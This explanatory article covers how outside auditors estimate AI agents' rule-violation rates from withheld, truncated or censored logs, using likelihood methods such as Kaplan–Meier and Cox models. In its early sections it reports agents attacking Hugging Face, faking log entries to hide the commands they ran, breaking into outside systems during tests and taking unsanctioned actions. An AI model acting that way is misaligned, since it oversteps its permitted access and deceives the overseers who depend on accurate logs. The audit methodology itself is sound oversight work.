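# Estimating how an AI system behaves from summary statistics when its logs are cut short, missing or withheld

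## What do outside auditors of AI systems get to see?

An audit of an AI system is an examination by people who do not work for the company that built it. In 2026, auditors are most concerned with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, running commands and reading the results until they finish or something stops them. Auditors want to know how often an agent does something it should not. The most direct way to find out is to read the records of its work and count, but outsiders can rarely do this. Developers keep most of the records private and publish totals, rates and written arguments instead, and the records themselves have gaps. Statisticians have long worked with incomplete data, often using maximum likelihood, a method that picks the value of an unknown quantity that would make the observed data most probable. How useful the method is to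 an auditor depends on what data the auditor has.

### What a log contains

A run is one attempt by an AI system at one task. A log, or transcript, is the stored record of a run. An agent's log typically contains the agent's instructions, its actions, the output those actions returned, and often its chain of thought, which is the text in which the model reasons before it acts.

One of the fullest public descriptions of such logs is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark found a way to exchange messages that OpenAI had not intended, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later let three outside researchers, two from METR and one on contract to it, study the logs on its premises for six days.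 The investigation drew on about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The logs gave a run's approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those.

OpenAI said these logs were unredacted, but they were still incomplete. Most were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' isolated environments had reset, and an unknown fraction seemed to end early. In over 7% of the logs, agents had faked entries so that the log showed a different command from the one they ran, though every case METR found was a small and obvious test of the technique. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their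 message board. OpenAI wanted the investigation to succeed, and the coverage it gave METR was good, about the best that an outsider has had.

Developers have several reasons for withholding logs, and the one they state most openly is commercial secrecy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withheld evidence from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Security is another reason, since a log of a successful attack can show others how to repeat it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, but the company would keep a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep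 up with frontier AI development?* for *Scientific American*. Logs from products in everyday use also raise privacy concerns, because they contain whatever customers typed, including medical questions and company documents. A developer can have good reason to cite privacy even if withholding the logs also serves its own interests.

### What developers publish instead

The public gets roughly three kinds of document, including system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes how it performed in tests. A risk report gives a company's argument that the danger from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August addresses misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, in a series of numbered claims, including that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic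 details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and a new edition appears every three to six months. It is mainly an argument with selected evidence, and readers cannot recompute its conclusions from the underlying records.

Incident counts are closer to data. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how they were found. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed, which Anthropic noticed only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged for signs of internet access. It found no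 further case of similar or worse severity.

Dividing four incidents by 481 million runs does not give the rate at which Claude misbehaves, because the count covers only incidents above a certain severity and many of the runs gave the model no way to reach an outside system. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a more general problem, which is that companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, wrote it in a personal capacity.

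### Levels of access

California's AI safety law does not require developers to use outside auditors, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local has pointed out, so an auditor there sees what the company agrees to show. The 2026 agreements differ widely.

Auditors with the least access see only a report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal version of the August document and called their review "relatively lightweight". Such reviewers can check whether the argument is coherent and whether the evidence, if accurate, would support it, but not whether the evidence is accurate. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR had questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

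Some reviewers get supporting material along with the report. Anthropic shared additional non-public documents for an earlier review, in which METR (2026) examined the case Anthropic had made in February about AI automating research and development. Part of that case was a staff survey on how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as negative, an error that matters more in a small survey. METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

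METR had much more evidence in November 2026. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the August report and "extensive other non-public data". METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The private and public versions of the report differed on this point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. Readers of the public statement could not tell whether the figure was 1.97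 or 1.3.

METR's October and November reviews covered different sections of the August report, one on whether models might act against their developer and the other on how far they speed up research. Nobody knows what METR would have concluded about either section with the other level of access, so comparing the reviews doesn't show that better access led to the sharper finding.

Outside auditors sometimes get to use the models themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they monitored them. An evaluator with access to a model can create new runs. These show how the model behaves for the evaluator, which is only indirect evidence of how it behaves at work inside the company. In the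 Hugging Face investigation, METR could read logs of what the agents had done but could not query the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated.

Outside evaluators have the most complete records when they run the tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI knew the number of runs and the conditions they were run under, information that most outside readers of a safety statistic lack.

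Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. The work at OpenAI gives his view some support, since METR questioned nine of the company's researchers to understand, among other things, how OpenAI had put the datasets together. But to find out how often a system does something, an auditor still needs either the logs or numbers that someone has computed from them.

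### What the law makes developers report

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. According to the policy-tracking firm MultiState (2025), these companies must write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

OpenAI had no duty under the law to report the Hugging Face break-in, although it looked like the kind of event legislators had written the law for. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The likely reason is the law's narrow definition of a critical incident. According to Mission Local, the duty covers a limited set of events that occur outside evaluations, such as injury, death or dangerously deceptive behaviour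 by a model, and the OpenAI agents were taking part in an evaluation. The San Francisco Public Press also reported that lawmakers had weakened an earlier provision so that companies must report hacking only if it causes physical harm, and nobody has reported physical harm from this attack. The public learned of the attack from OpenAI and the investigators it had invited.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified them about the Hugging Face incident. It also notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

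New York's RAISE Act was at first stricter than California's SB 53. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the bill the legislature passed required reports even of incidents that had only the potential for serious harm, and it let officials inspect most of what companies had redacted from their safety plans. The amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 is closer to California's law and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count New York and Illinois among the states that have followed California's lead.

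Incident duties of this kind produce accounts of single events, which limits their use for estimating how a system behaves. A lower reporting threshold would not fix this. A regulator who receives two reports in a year learns that at least two bad things happened, but without the number of runs, cannot tell whether the system is becoming safer or people are using it less.

### Rates, errors and likelihood

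The AISI result is small enough to show how an estimate works. The auditor first states exactly what they want to estimate, which is called the target quantity. Here it is the share of runs in which Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions in this exercise, with the internet on and the safeguards off. "How often Mythos 5 misbehaves" would be too vague. The auditor then needs an estimator, a rule for turning data into a guess at the target. The obvious one here divides the number of runs with unsanctioned actions by the total number of runs, which gives 9/43, or 20.9%.

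Judging that guess requires a model of how the data arose. In the simplest model, every run has the same probability p of being bad, whatever happened in earlier runs. If AISI repeated the exercise, the share of bad runs would vary by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Under this model it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of runs. With p at 20.9% and n at 43, the standard error is 6.2 percentage points, so true rates from about 9% to 33% lie within two standard errors of the estimate.

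Bias, a different kind of error, is the gap between the target and the average of the estimates over all those repetitions. It is zero for the coin and the target just described. But if the auditor wanted the rate among Anthropic's ordinary customers, who have the safeguards on and mostly do not ask for hacking, 20.9% would probably be far too high. Another thousand runs of the same exercise would shrink the standard error but not the bias.

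The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, read as a function of the unknown quantity. For nine bad runs in 43 it is

L(p) = 563,921,995 × p^9 × (1 − p)^34,

where the large number counts the ways in which nine bad runs can fall among 43. If p were 10%, a result of exactly nine would have a probability of 1.6%. At 30% the probability is 6.0%, and at 20.9% it reaches its highest value, 14.8%. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore 20.9%, the same as the simple share. These figures are not the probabilities that p has one value or another. They rank the candidate values by how well each would have predicted what AISI saw.

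With a single coin and complete data, maximum likelihood only gives the estimate anyone would have made without it. It becomes useful when the data are less tidy. The example from here on is an invented developer whose agents complete a million runs in one quarter. A violation is a run in which the system breaks a rule the developer gave it. Most runs are short, and few of those are violations. Long runs are violations much more often.

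| Kind of run | Runs | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 900,000 | 9,000 | 1% |
| Long | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 29,000 | 2.9% |

The developer holds the whole table. It gives the auditor one summary statistic, a number computed from many logs: 2.9%.

Assume for now that the developer has counted honestly and without error. The published figure of 2.9% then gives the auditor the exact share of last quarter's runs with a violation, but it is a poor guide to most other quantities. A customer who plans to use the agents for long tasks faces a rate of 20%, about seven times the published one. If long runs grow from a tenth of the total to three tenths, the overall rate will rise to 6.7% (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20%), even if the system behaves exactly as before on each kind of task. The auditor also cannot calculate a standard error without knowing the number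 of runs. A rate of 2.9% might mean 29 violations in 1,000 runs, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, or 29,000 in a million, with one of about 0.02 points.

Some raw logs would help if they came from the right runs. If the developer released 1,000 logs, all from short runs, the auditor would expect to find about ten violations and would estimate the overall rate at about 1%, which is 1.9 points too low. Releasing 100,000 such logs would make the standard error tiny but would not reduce the bias.

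The coin model fails here too. With 29,000 violations in a million runs, its best-fitting rate is 2.9%, which matches neither the short runs nor the long ones. A system with a 2.9% chance of breaking a rule on every run would have produced the same published figure, as would one that never broke a rule on short runs but did on 29% of long ones. The figure alone can't be used to distinguish either of these from the actual system.

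## How can likelihood be maximised when part of the model is left open?

The coin model failed on the invented developer's data because it gave every run the same chance of a violation. An auditor can fix that by letting the chance depend on task length, but then has to choose the shape of that dependence, and a wrong shape causes bias. The auditor can instead leave that shape, or some other part of the model, unspecified and still use maximum likelihood.

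### Choosing what to leave open

A parametric model describes the data with a fixed number of unknown numbers. For yes/no outcomes the usual choice is the logistic model, here

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × ln(task length),

where p is the chance of a violation and p/(1 − p) is its odds. The auditor has to estimate only a and b. Suppose all the developer's short runs were on ten-minute tasks and all its long runs on 160-minute tasks. The logistic curve through the two observed rates, 1% and 20%, gives 4.8% for a 40-minute task, although the developer has never run one. If the true rate stays near 1% for two hours and then jumps, 4.8% is far too high, and nothing in the data would show it.

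METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, depends on a curve of this kind. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time, which METR estimates from a logistic curve of success against task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve that only had to fall as tasks got longer. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains on METR's chart. The flexible curve also predicted results left out of the fitting better than the logistic curve did.

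A nonparametric model allows any violation rate at any length. It contains no formula to get wrong, but it gives no figure for 40-minute tasks until someone runs some. A semi-parametric model lies in between: it has a few parameters of interest and at least one function that the analyst leaves unspecified. The definition is loose, as van der Vaart, in *Semiparametric Statistics*, a set of lectures from 1999, readily admits. One of his examples would suit an auditor who wants to know how much internet access raises the odds of a violation:

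ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ × (internet access) + η(task length).

Internet access is coded as 1 when on and 0 when off. The parameter θ is a single number, while η can be any smooth function. Cox's model for survival times, the most widely used semi-parametric model, has a similar structure.

An auditor can also keep the logistic curve and leave open the mix of tasks, meaning the share of runs at each length. The developer may not disclose the mix, and real task lengths rarely follow a neat formula. The probability of a record is the probability that such a task comes up, multiplied by the probability of its outcome given the task. The likelihood of all the records therefore splits into one factor that contains only the mix and another that contains only a and b, so the values of a and b that maximise it are the same whatever the mix was. Scott and Wild (2006), in *Calculating efficient semiparametric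 estimators for a broad class of missing-data problems*, note that this is convenient when there are too many explanatory variables to model realistically. The auditor can then apply the fitted curve to a different mix, such as that of a customer who runs mostly long tasks.

Whether the auditor can estimate the curve (the violation rate at each run length) separately from the mix of run lengths depends on how the logs were sampled. Suppose the developer releases 1,000 logs with violations and 1,000 without, each set drawn at random. About 690 of the violating logs will come from long runs, but only about 82 of the clean ones will. Dividing 690 by the total of 772 long runs gives a violation rate of 89%, but the true rate for long runs is 20%. The correct likelihood for such a sample includes the overall chance of a violation, which is the curve averaged over the mix, so the auditor has to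 estimate both together. Scott and Wild do this without assuming a formula for the mix. They put an unknown weight on each value that appears in the data.

### A likelihood made of weights

An auditor can define a likelihood without assuming a formula for the distribution, by giving each observed record a probability. Suppose there are n distinct records and record i has probability pᵢ, with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. The likelihood of the sample is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Raising any probability raises the product, so at the maximum they add up to exactly 1. If two of them, a and b, differ, replacing both with their average keeps the total the same but raises their product from ab to ab + ((a − b)/2)². The likelihood is therefore largest when every record has probability 1/n. With four records, for example, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a likelihood of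 0.0024, while equal probabilities give about 0.0039.

The observed distribution is thus itself a maximum likelihood estimate. In the AISI exercise, each of the 43 runs gets a weight of 1/43, so the nine bad ones add up to 20.9%, the same answer as before. Smooth probability curves would not work here because, as van der Vaart notes, an ever taller and thinner spike over a single observation would raise the likelihood without limit.

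Owen (1988), in *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence Intervals for a Single Functional*, turned this into a way of measuring uncertainty. Imagine ten runs in which an agent took forbidden actions: none in seven of the runs, and one, two and seven in the other three. The average is 1.0 per run. To judge whether the true average could be 2, the auditor looks for the weights with the largest product among all those that make the weighted average equal 2. Calculus gives them as

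wᵢ = 1/(n × (1 + λ(xᵢ − μ))),

where xᵢ is the count in run i, μ is the average on trial and λ is whatever number makes the weighted average come out at μ. The auditor then divides the product of these weights by the product of equal weights.

| Average on trial | Weight on the run with seven actions | Product relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 24.4% | 0.50 |
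| 3.0 | 39.4% | 0.11 |

Owen proved that in large samples, minus twice the logarithm of this ratio follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, just as for an ordinary parametric likelihood ratio. A 95% interval therefore contains every average whose ratio is above about 0.15, which here means 0.2 to 2.8. Taking two standard errors either side of the average would give −0.4 to 2.4, which includes negative values that are impossible for a count of forbidden actions. The first interval avoids this problem, although ten records are too few to trust its 95% figure.

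The theorem requires independent records and a distribution without very heavy tails. It also requires Owen's restriction that only values in the sample receive probability. Without this restriction, the interval for an average would be unbounded, because moving a tiny share of the probability to an enormous value would barely reduce the likelihood but could make the average as large as one liked. The restriction matters a great deal in a safety audit, because the interval covers only harms of roughly the sizes already seen. If one run could do a million times more damage than any in the sample, the logs alone can't give an upper limit on the average damage.

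Qin and Lawless (1994), in *Empirical Likelihood and General Estimating Equations*, extended the method from averages to any quantity that an estimating equation defines. An estimating equation requires an expression to average zero at the true value. If X is the number of forbidden actions in a run and T is its duration in hours, the rate per hour is the θ for which X − θT averages zero. The auditor can use more equations than unknowns, so published totals can later be added as constraints. But some value of θ has to satisfy all the equations. Schennach (2007), in *Point Estimation with Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood*, showed that otherwise the estimate's error may stop shrinking at the usual rate as the sample grows.

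### Maximising out the unknown function

The table above is a simple example of a profile likelihood. For each value of the parameter, the auditor finds the version of the unknown part that fits best, records how high the likelihood gets, and moves on to the next value. In the internet-access model, the auditor would fix θ at 0, find the best curve η for that θ, note the likelihood, and repeat for θ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The result is a curve in θ alone, and its peak is at the maximum likelihood estimate. (When η can be any smooth function the auditor also has to penalise wiggliness, or the best η will simply chase every outcome.)

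Murphy and Van der Vaart (2000) showed in *On profile likelihood* that semi-parametric profile likelihoods behave like ordinary likelihoods, even though the analyst uses the data to choose a whole function for each value of θ. Near the peak, the logarithm of the profile likelihood is approximately a parabola, and its curvature gives the standard error. If the logarithm falls by 0.5 when θ moves 0.2 away from the peak, the standard error is 0.2. The values of θ for which the logarithm is less than 1.92 below its peak form a 95% interval.

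For a yes/no outcome, the calculation can take little computation. Scott and Wild start with one unknown weight for every distinct task in the sample, possibly thousands of them, and show that a single unknown number can replace them all.

Van der Vaart writes that likelihood theory for semi-parametric models "falls short of the beautiful and simple theory for parametric models", and that his general version of the parabola result is "firmly believed" to hold rather than proved under precise conditions. For models that average over an unknown distribution, he knew of only a handful of cases in which anyone had shown maximum likelihood to be as precise as possible. An auditor using one of these models should first test the method on simulated logs with a known right answer.

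### What an open function costs

Leaving a function open usually makes estimates less precise, and the efficiency bound gives the smallest possible loss of precision. A semi-parametric model contains many parametric models that include the truth. Each has its own Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. An estimator that works throughout the semi-parametric model must work in every one of these smaller models, so its large-sample variance must be at least as large as each of their bounds. *Semiparametric Efficient Fusion of Individual Data and Summary Statistics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the semi-parametric efficiency bound as the supremum, in effect the largest, of these Cramér–Rao bounds.

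Leaving a function open reduces precision more when that function can closely match the effect that the auditor wants to measure. Suppose the outcome is a score with equal noise in every run, half the tasks are short and half long, and internet access is on for 10% of the short ones and 90% of the long ones. If the auditor assumes that length has no effect, the information about θ, the effect of internet access, is proportional to the variance of internet access over all runs, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the effect of length is left open, only the variance among tasks of the same length counts, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many runs for the same precision. In the hardest parametric model here, the effect of length rises and falls with the share of runs that have internet access, so the effects of length and internet access are difficult to tell apart.

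An auditor who designs the test can avoid this loss of information by switching internet access on or off with a coin flip. The variance is then 0.25 at both lengths, and leaving the effect of length open loses no information. If the developer gave internet access to every long task and no short ones, the information would be zero, and no number of runs could separate the two effects.

### Many tasks, few runs of each

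Maximum likelihood can also fail outright. Neyman and Scott (1948), in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*, considered an instrument that measures many different quantities a few times each, always with the same precision. An audit in which an agent attempts each of many tasks twice has the same form. Each task has its own true average score, and the auditor wants to estimate σ², the variance between runs of the same task, to learn how consistent the agent is.

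If the two scores on a task are 10 and 14, the maximum likelihood estimate of that task's average is 12. Both scores are 2 away from it, so the average squared distance is 4. This is too small on average, because the estimated average always lies midway between the two scores and the true average generally does not. If the scores differ by d, the task contributes d²/4 to the variance estimate. Since d² averages 2σ², the estimate converges to σ²/2, half the true variance. More tasks do not help, because each adds another unknown average. With a million tasks, the auditor would report this wrong value with a tiny standard error.

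With n runs per task, the estimate converges to (n − 1)/n of the true value, which is 90% for ten runs. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias. Neyman and Scott knew this but considered it irrelevant, because maximum likelihood does not produce the correction by itself and other models may have no correction this simple.

The error can be worse with yes/no outcomes. Suppose an agent attempts each task once with internet access and once without, and an auditor fits a logistic model with a separate difficulty for every task. Tasks on which both runs end the same way provide no information about the effect of access. If 400 tasks have exactly one violation, 300 of them with access and 100 without, the correct estimate is that access triples the odds of a violation (300/100). Maximum likelihood gives a ninefold increase instead, because each task's difficulty is fitted to only two runs.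 The auditor can avoid this error by using only the split among the 400 tasks, which does not depend on their difficulties.

Estimation can still work when the number of unknowns grows with the number of records. Owen's method has n − 1 free weights for n records and still gives valid intervals, which Owen called "perhaps surprising". But when an auditor gives every task its own parameter, a large total number of runs does not guarantee reliable estimates. A common precaution is to assume something about how task difficulties are spread, which avoids having thousands of free parameters. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fits one number for each task and one for each agent, with priors that pull them all towards zero. Nguyen and Fithian instead treat each task's difficulty as a random draw from a bell curve centred on the typical difficulty for tasks of its length.

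The number of repeats worth running depends on how much runs of the same task differ. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent given the task's length. In such data, a tenth run of the same task adds little, and counting it as an independent observation overstates the evidence. Agents were much less consistent in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), where 42% of the combinations of task and agent setup, across four tasks, finished in some runs but not in others.

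Some questions cannot be answered without repeated runs of the same task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, studied whether an agent's risk of failing rises or falls as it works through a task, and left the distribution of task difficulty open. Zhao proved that, with one run per task, a rising, a constant and a falling risk can all produce exactly the same curve of success against task length. A second run of each task can distinguish them. In one of Zhao's examples, at the length where half of single runs succeed, both runs of a pair succeed 33% of the time if the risk falls, 36% if it is constant and 43% if it rises.

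These figures depend on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be alone. Zhao tested this by giving a language model chains of arithmetic. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Zhao could see the difference because every step was recorded. A table of final successes and failures would generally have hidden it.

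## What does a run that was stopped early tell us?

Even a complete log covers only the part of the run that took place. Many runs end before the agent has finished its task or broken a rule, because they hit a time or spending limit or a machine crashes. If an agent worked for two hours without a violation and then hit its time limit, the auditor knows that a first violation would have come after more than two hours, but not when, or whether it would have come at all. Statisticians call such a record censored and analyze it with methods from survival analysis, the study of how long it takes for an event to happen. These methods were first used for events such as a patient's death or the failure of a machine part, and here the event is the first violation in a run.

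### Kinds of censoring

Let S(t) be the probability that a run would last t hours without a violation. A record is right-censored if observation ended before any violation, as with the two-hour run above. It is left-censored if the violation had already happened when observation began. For example, logging might start an hour into the run, after the agent has already deleted a protected file, with the deletion evident from the first entry. A record is interval-censored if the violation happened between two checks, which is common when a developer inspects an agent's work every few hours but doesn't record each action.

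Each record contributes one factor to the likelihood. Suppose that S(1) is 99%, S(2) is 97% and S(3) is 93%.

| Record | Kind of censoring | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation when the time limit came at hour 2 | Right | S(2) | 0.97 |
| Violation before logging began at hour 1 | Left | 1 − S(1) | 0.01 |
| Violation between checks at hours 1 and 3 | Interval | S(1) − S(3) | 0.06 |

If a run's violation was logged to the minute, the run's factor is the probability of a violation in that minute. The auditor multiplies the factors of all the runs and looks for the curve S that makes the product largest. As with Owen's weights, the auditor doesn't have to assume a formula for the curve.

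*The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data* (Turnbull, 1976) distinguishes censoring from truncation, in which the analyst never learns that a record existed. If a developer deleted the logs of all runs shorter than an hour, a run that reached hour 2 without a violation would contribute S(2)/S(1) to the likelihood, because only runs that lasted at least an hour could enter the data.

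### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Suppose the invented developer lets an auditor see the logs of 1,000 runs on new tasks that each take more than three hours. Many of the runs stop early.

| Hour | Runs at the start | Violations | Other stops | Risk in that hour | Still without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 190 | 1% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 16 | 284 | 2% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 20 | 0 | 4% | 93.1% |

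The last column multiplies the hourly chances of avoiding a violation, which gives 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.931 by hour 3, so the estimated risk of a violation by then is 6.9%. This is the product-limit estimate from Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), now usually called the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

Counting the 474 stopped runs as clean gives 46 violations in 1,000 runs, or 4.6%, which is too low because some of those runs would have gone on to break a rule. Dropping them gives 46 in 526, or 8.7%, which is too high because a run with a violation in the first hour stays in the sample, while a run that was clean for the first hour and then hit its time limit does not. Kaplan and Meier warned against dropping such records. In their example, they estimated two-year survival at 12.7%, but ignoring the items that left observation after one year would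 have given 1.8%, which they called "an absurd result".

The estimate is also a maximum likelihood estimate. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the risks in each hour for a run that is still going, the likelihood is

q₁^10 × (1 − q₁)^990 × q₂^16 × (1 − q₂)^784 × q₃^20 × (1 − q₃)^480.

A run that was clean when it stopped at the end of hour 1 contributes only the factor 1 − q₁ to the product. Each q appears in its own part of the product, so the auditor can maximise the parts separately. Each part is a coin model like the one for the AISI exercise, and the estimates of q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 10/1,000, 16/800 and 20/500. The standard error of the 6.9% estimate is about one percentage point.

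An hourly table doesn't show the order of events within each hour. The calculation above assumes that every stop came at the end of its hour. If every stop had come at the start, only 810 runs would have been at risk in hour 1 and 516 in hour 2, and the estimate would be 8.1%. Exact times would remove this uncertainty. The estimate also can't extend past the longest observation, so from these data, the risk by hour 4 could be anything from 6.9% to 100%.

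When every run has the same limit, the Kaplan–Meier estimate at that limit is the simple share of runs that reached it without the event. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Agents took the small reward in about one in six trials. No trial stopped early for any other reason, so survival analysis could not improve on that figure, but it was useful for studying when agents took the small reward and how the risk varied between conditions.

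### When a run finishes

A run that was stopped early might have broken a rule later, but one that finished its task could not have. In the table, the tasks were too long for any run to finish. If all 474 stopped runs had instead finished their tasks, the share of runs that break a rule by hour 3 would be 4.6%. The Kaplan–Meier figure of 6.9% would then be an estimate of what that share would be if every task lasted at least three hours. If half the stops in each hour were finished tasks, the share would be between 5% and 6%. The auditor has to know why each run ended and whether the estimate is meant to describe the real runs or hypothetical longer ones.

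Statisticians call events that rule each other out competing risks. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies the idea to mathematics questions, with the number of tokens in place of time. One AI model was asked the same question repeatedly. It gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens on one attempt and a wrong answer after 3,032 on another, and on a third it was still calculating when it hit the limit of 4,096. A right answer contributes to the likelihood the probability that the model was still writing at that length, multiplied by the rate of correct endings at that length. For a wrong answer, the rate of wrong endings is used instead. An unfinished answer contributes only the probability that the model was still writing at the limit.

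Across ten model setups and 2,787 questions, when weaker models failed, they mostly gave wrong answers, while stronger models more often ran out of tokens. Measuring accuracy only on finished answers would therefore overstate the stronger models' performance.

In a safety test, the unfinished runs may be the well-behaved ones. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had access to a permitted tool that never worked and to a forbidden tool. No agent completed the task with either tool. An agent that stopped and replied was asked to continue, so it had no way to end the run while obeying the rules. In 15 of 21 combinations of model and scenario, runs most often ended because the agent ran out of resources. Dropping all runs that ended this way would have removed every agent that obeyed the rules until its resources ran out.

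### Violations between checks

The Kaplan–Meier formula does not work when the auditor knows only that a violation happened between two checks. Turnbull gave a simple method for this case. Suppose that of another 1,000 runs, all observed for two hours, 960 have no violation, 15 have one in hour 1 and five have one in hour 2. The other 20 were checked only once, at the end of hour 2, and that check found a violation that could have happened in either hour. The auditor starts by splitting the 20 evenly, giving 25 violations in hour 1 and 15 in hour 2. Hour 1 now has 25 of the 40 violations, so the auditor assigns it 25/40 of the 20 uncertain cases, or 12.5, which makes the new totals 27.5 and 12.5. The next round gives 28.75 and 11.25, and the totals eventually settle at 30 and 10.

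At that point the estimate is self-consistent, meaning that another round would not change it. Turnbull showed that maximum likelihood estimates are self-consistent and that each round raises the likelihood. The total of 40 never changes, so an auditor who only wants the risk by hour 2 does not need the method. If every run had only the one check, any split between the two hours would fit equally well. Frydman's *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the Distribution Function* (1994) later corrected Turnbull's account of where the estimated curve can rise when the data are both interval-censored and truncated.

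Turnbull also warned against completing the records selectively. Analysts can often find out what happened to some of the cases they lost, but this creates bias if they are more likely to succeed when the event has occurred. Turnbull thought an incomplete but unbiased sample could be better than a complete, biased one. For example, an auditor who persuades a developer to investigate only the stopped runs that later caused complaints will overestimate the risk.

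### Comparing runs with the Cox model

An auditor may want to know how much internet access raises the risk, rather than the risk itself. The hazard is the rate of violations at a given moment among runs that are still going without one. In Cox's model it is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx),

where x is 1 with internet access and 0 without. The baseline hazard h₀ can have any shape, and internet access multiplies it by the same number, r = e^β, throughout the run.

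Cox's partial likelihood estimates β without estimating h₀. For each violation, it uses the probability that the violation happened in this run rather than in another run still under observation. Suppose there are six runs, two with internet access, which multiplies the hazard by r, and four without. The first violation is in a run with access, and the probability that it would be that run is r/(2r + 4). A time limit then stops one of the runs without access, leaving one run with access and three without. The second violation is in a run without access, and the probability for that run is 1/(r + 3). The baseline hazard cancels out of both fractions because it multiplies every run's hazard alike. The stopped run counts only in the first fraction. The product of the fractions is largest when r is about 2.4, but it is 82% as large when r is 1, so these two violations are hardly any evidence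 that access matters.

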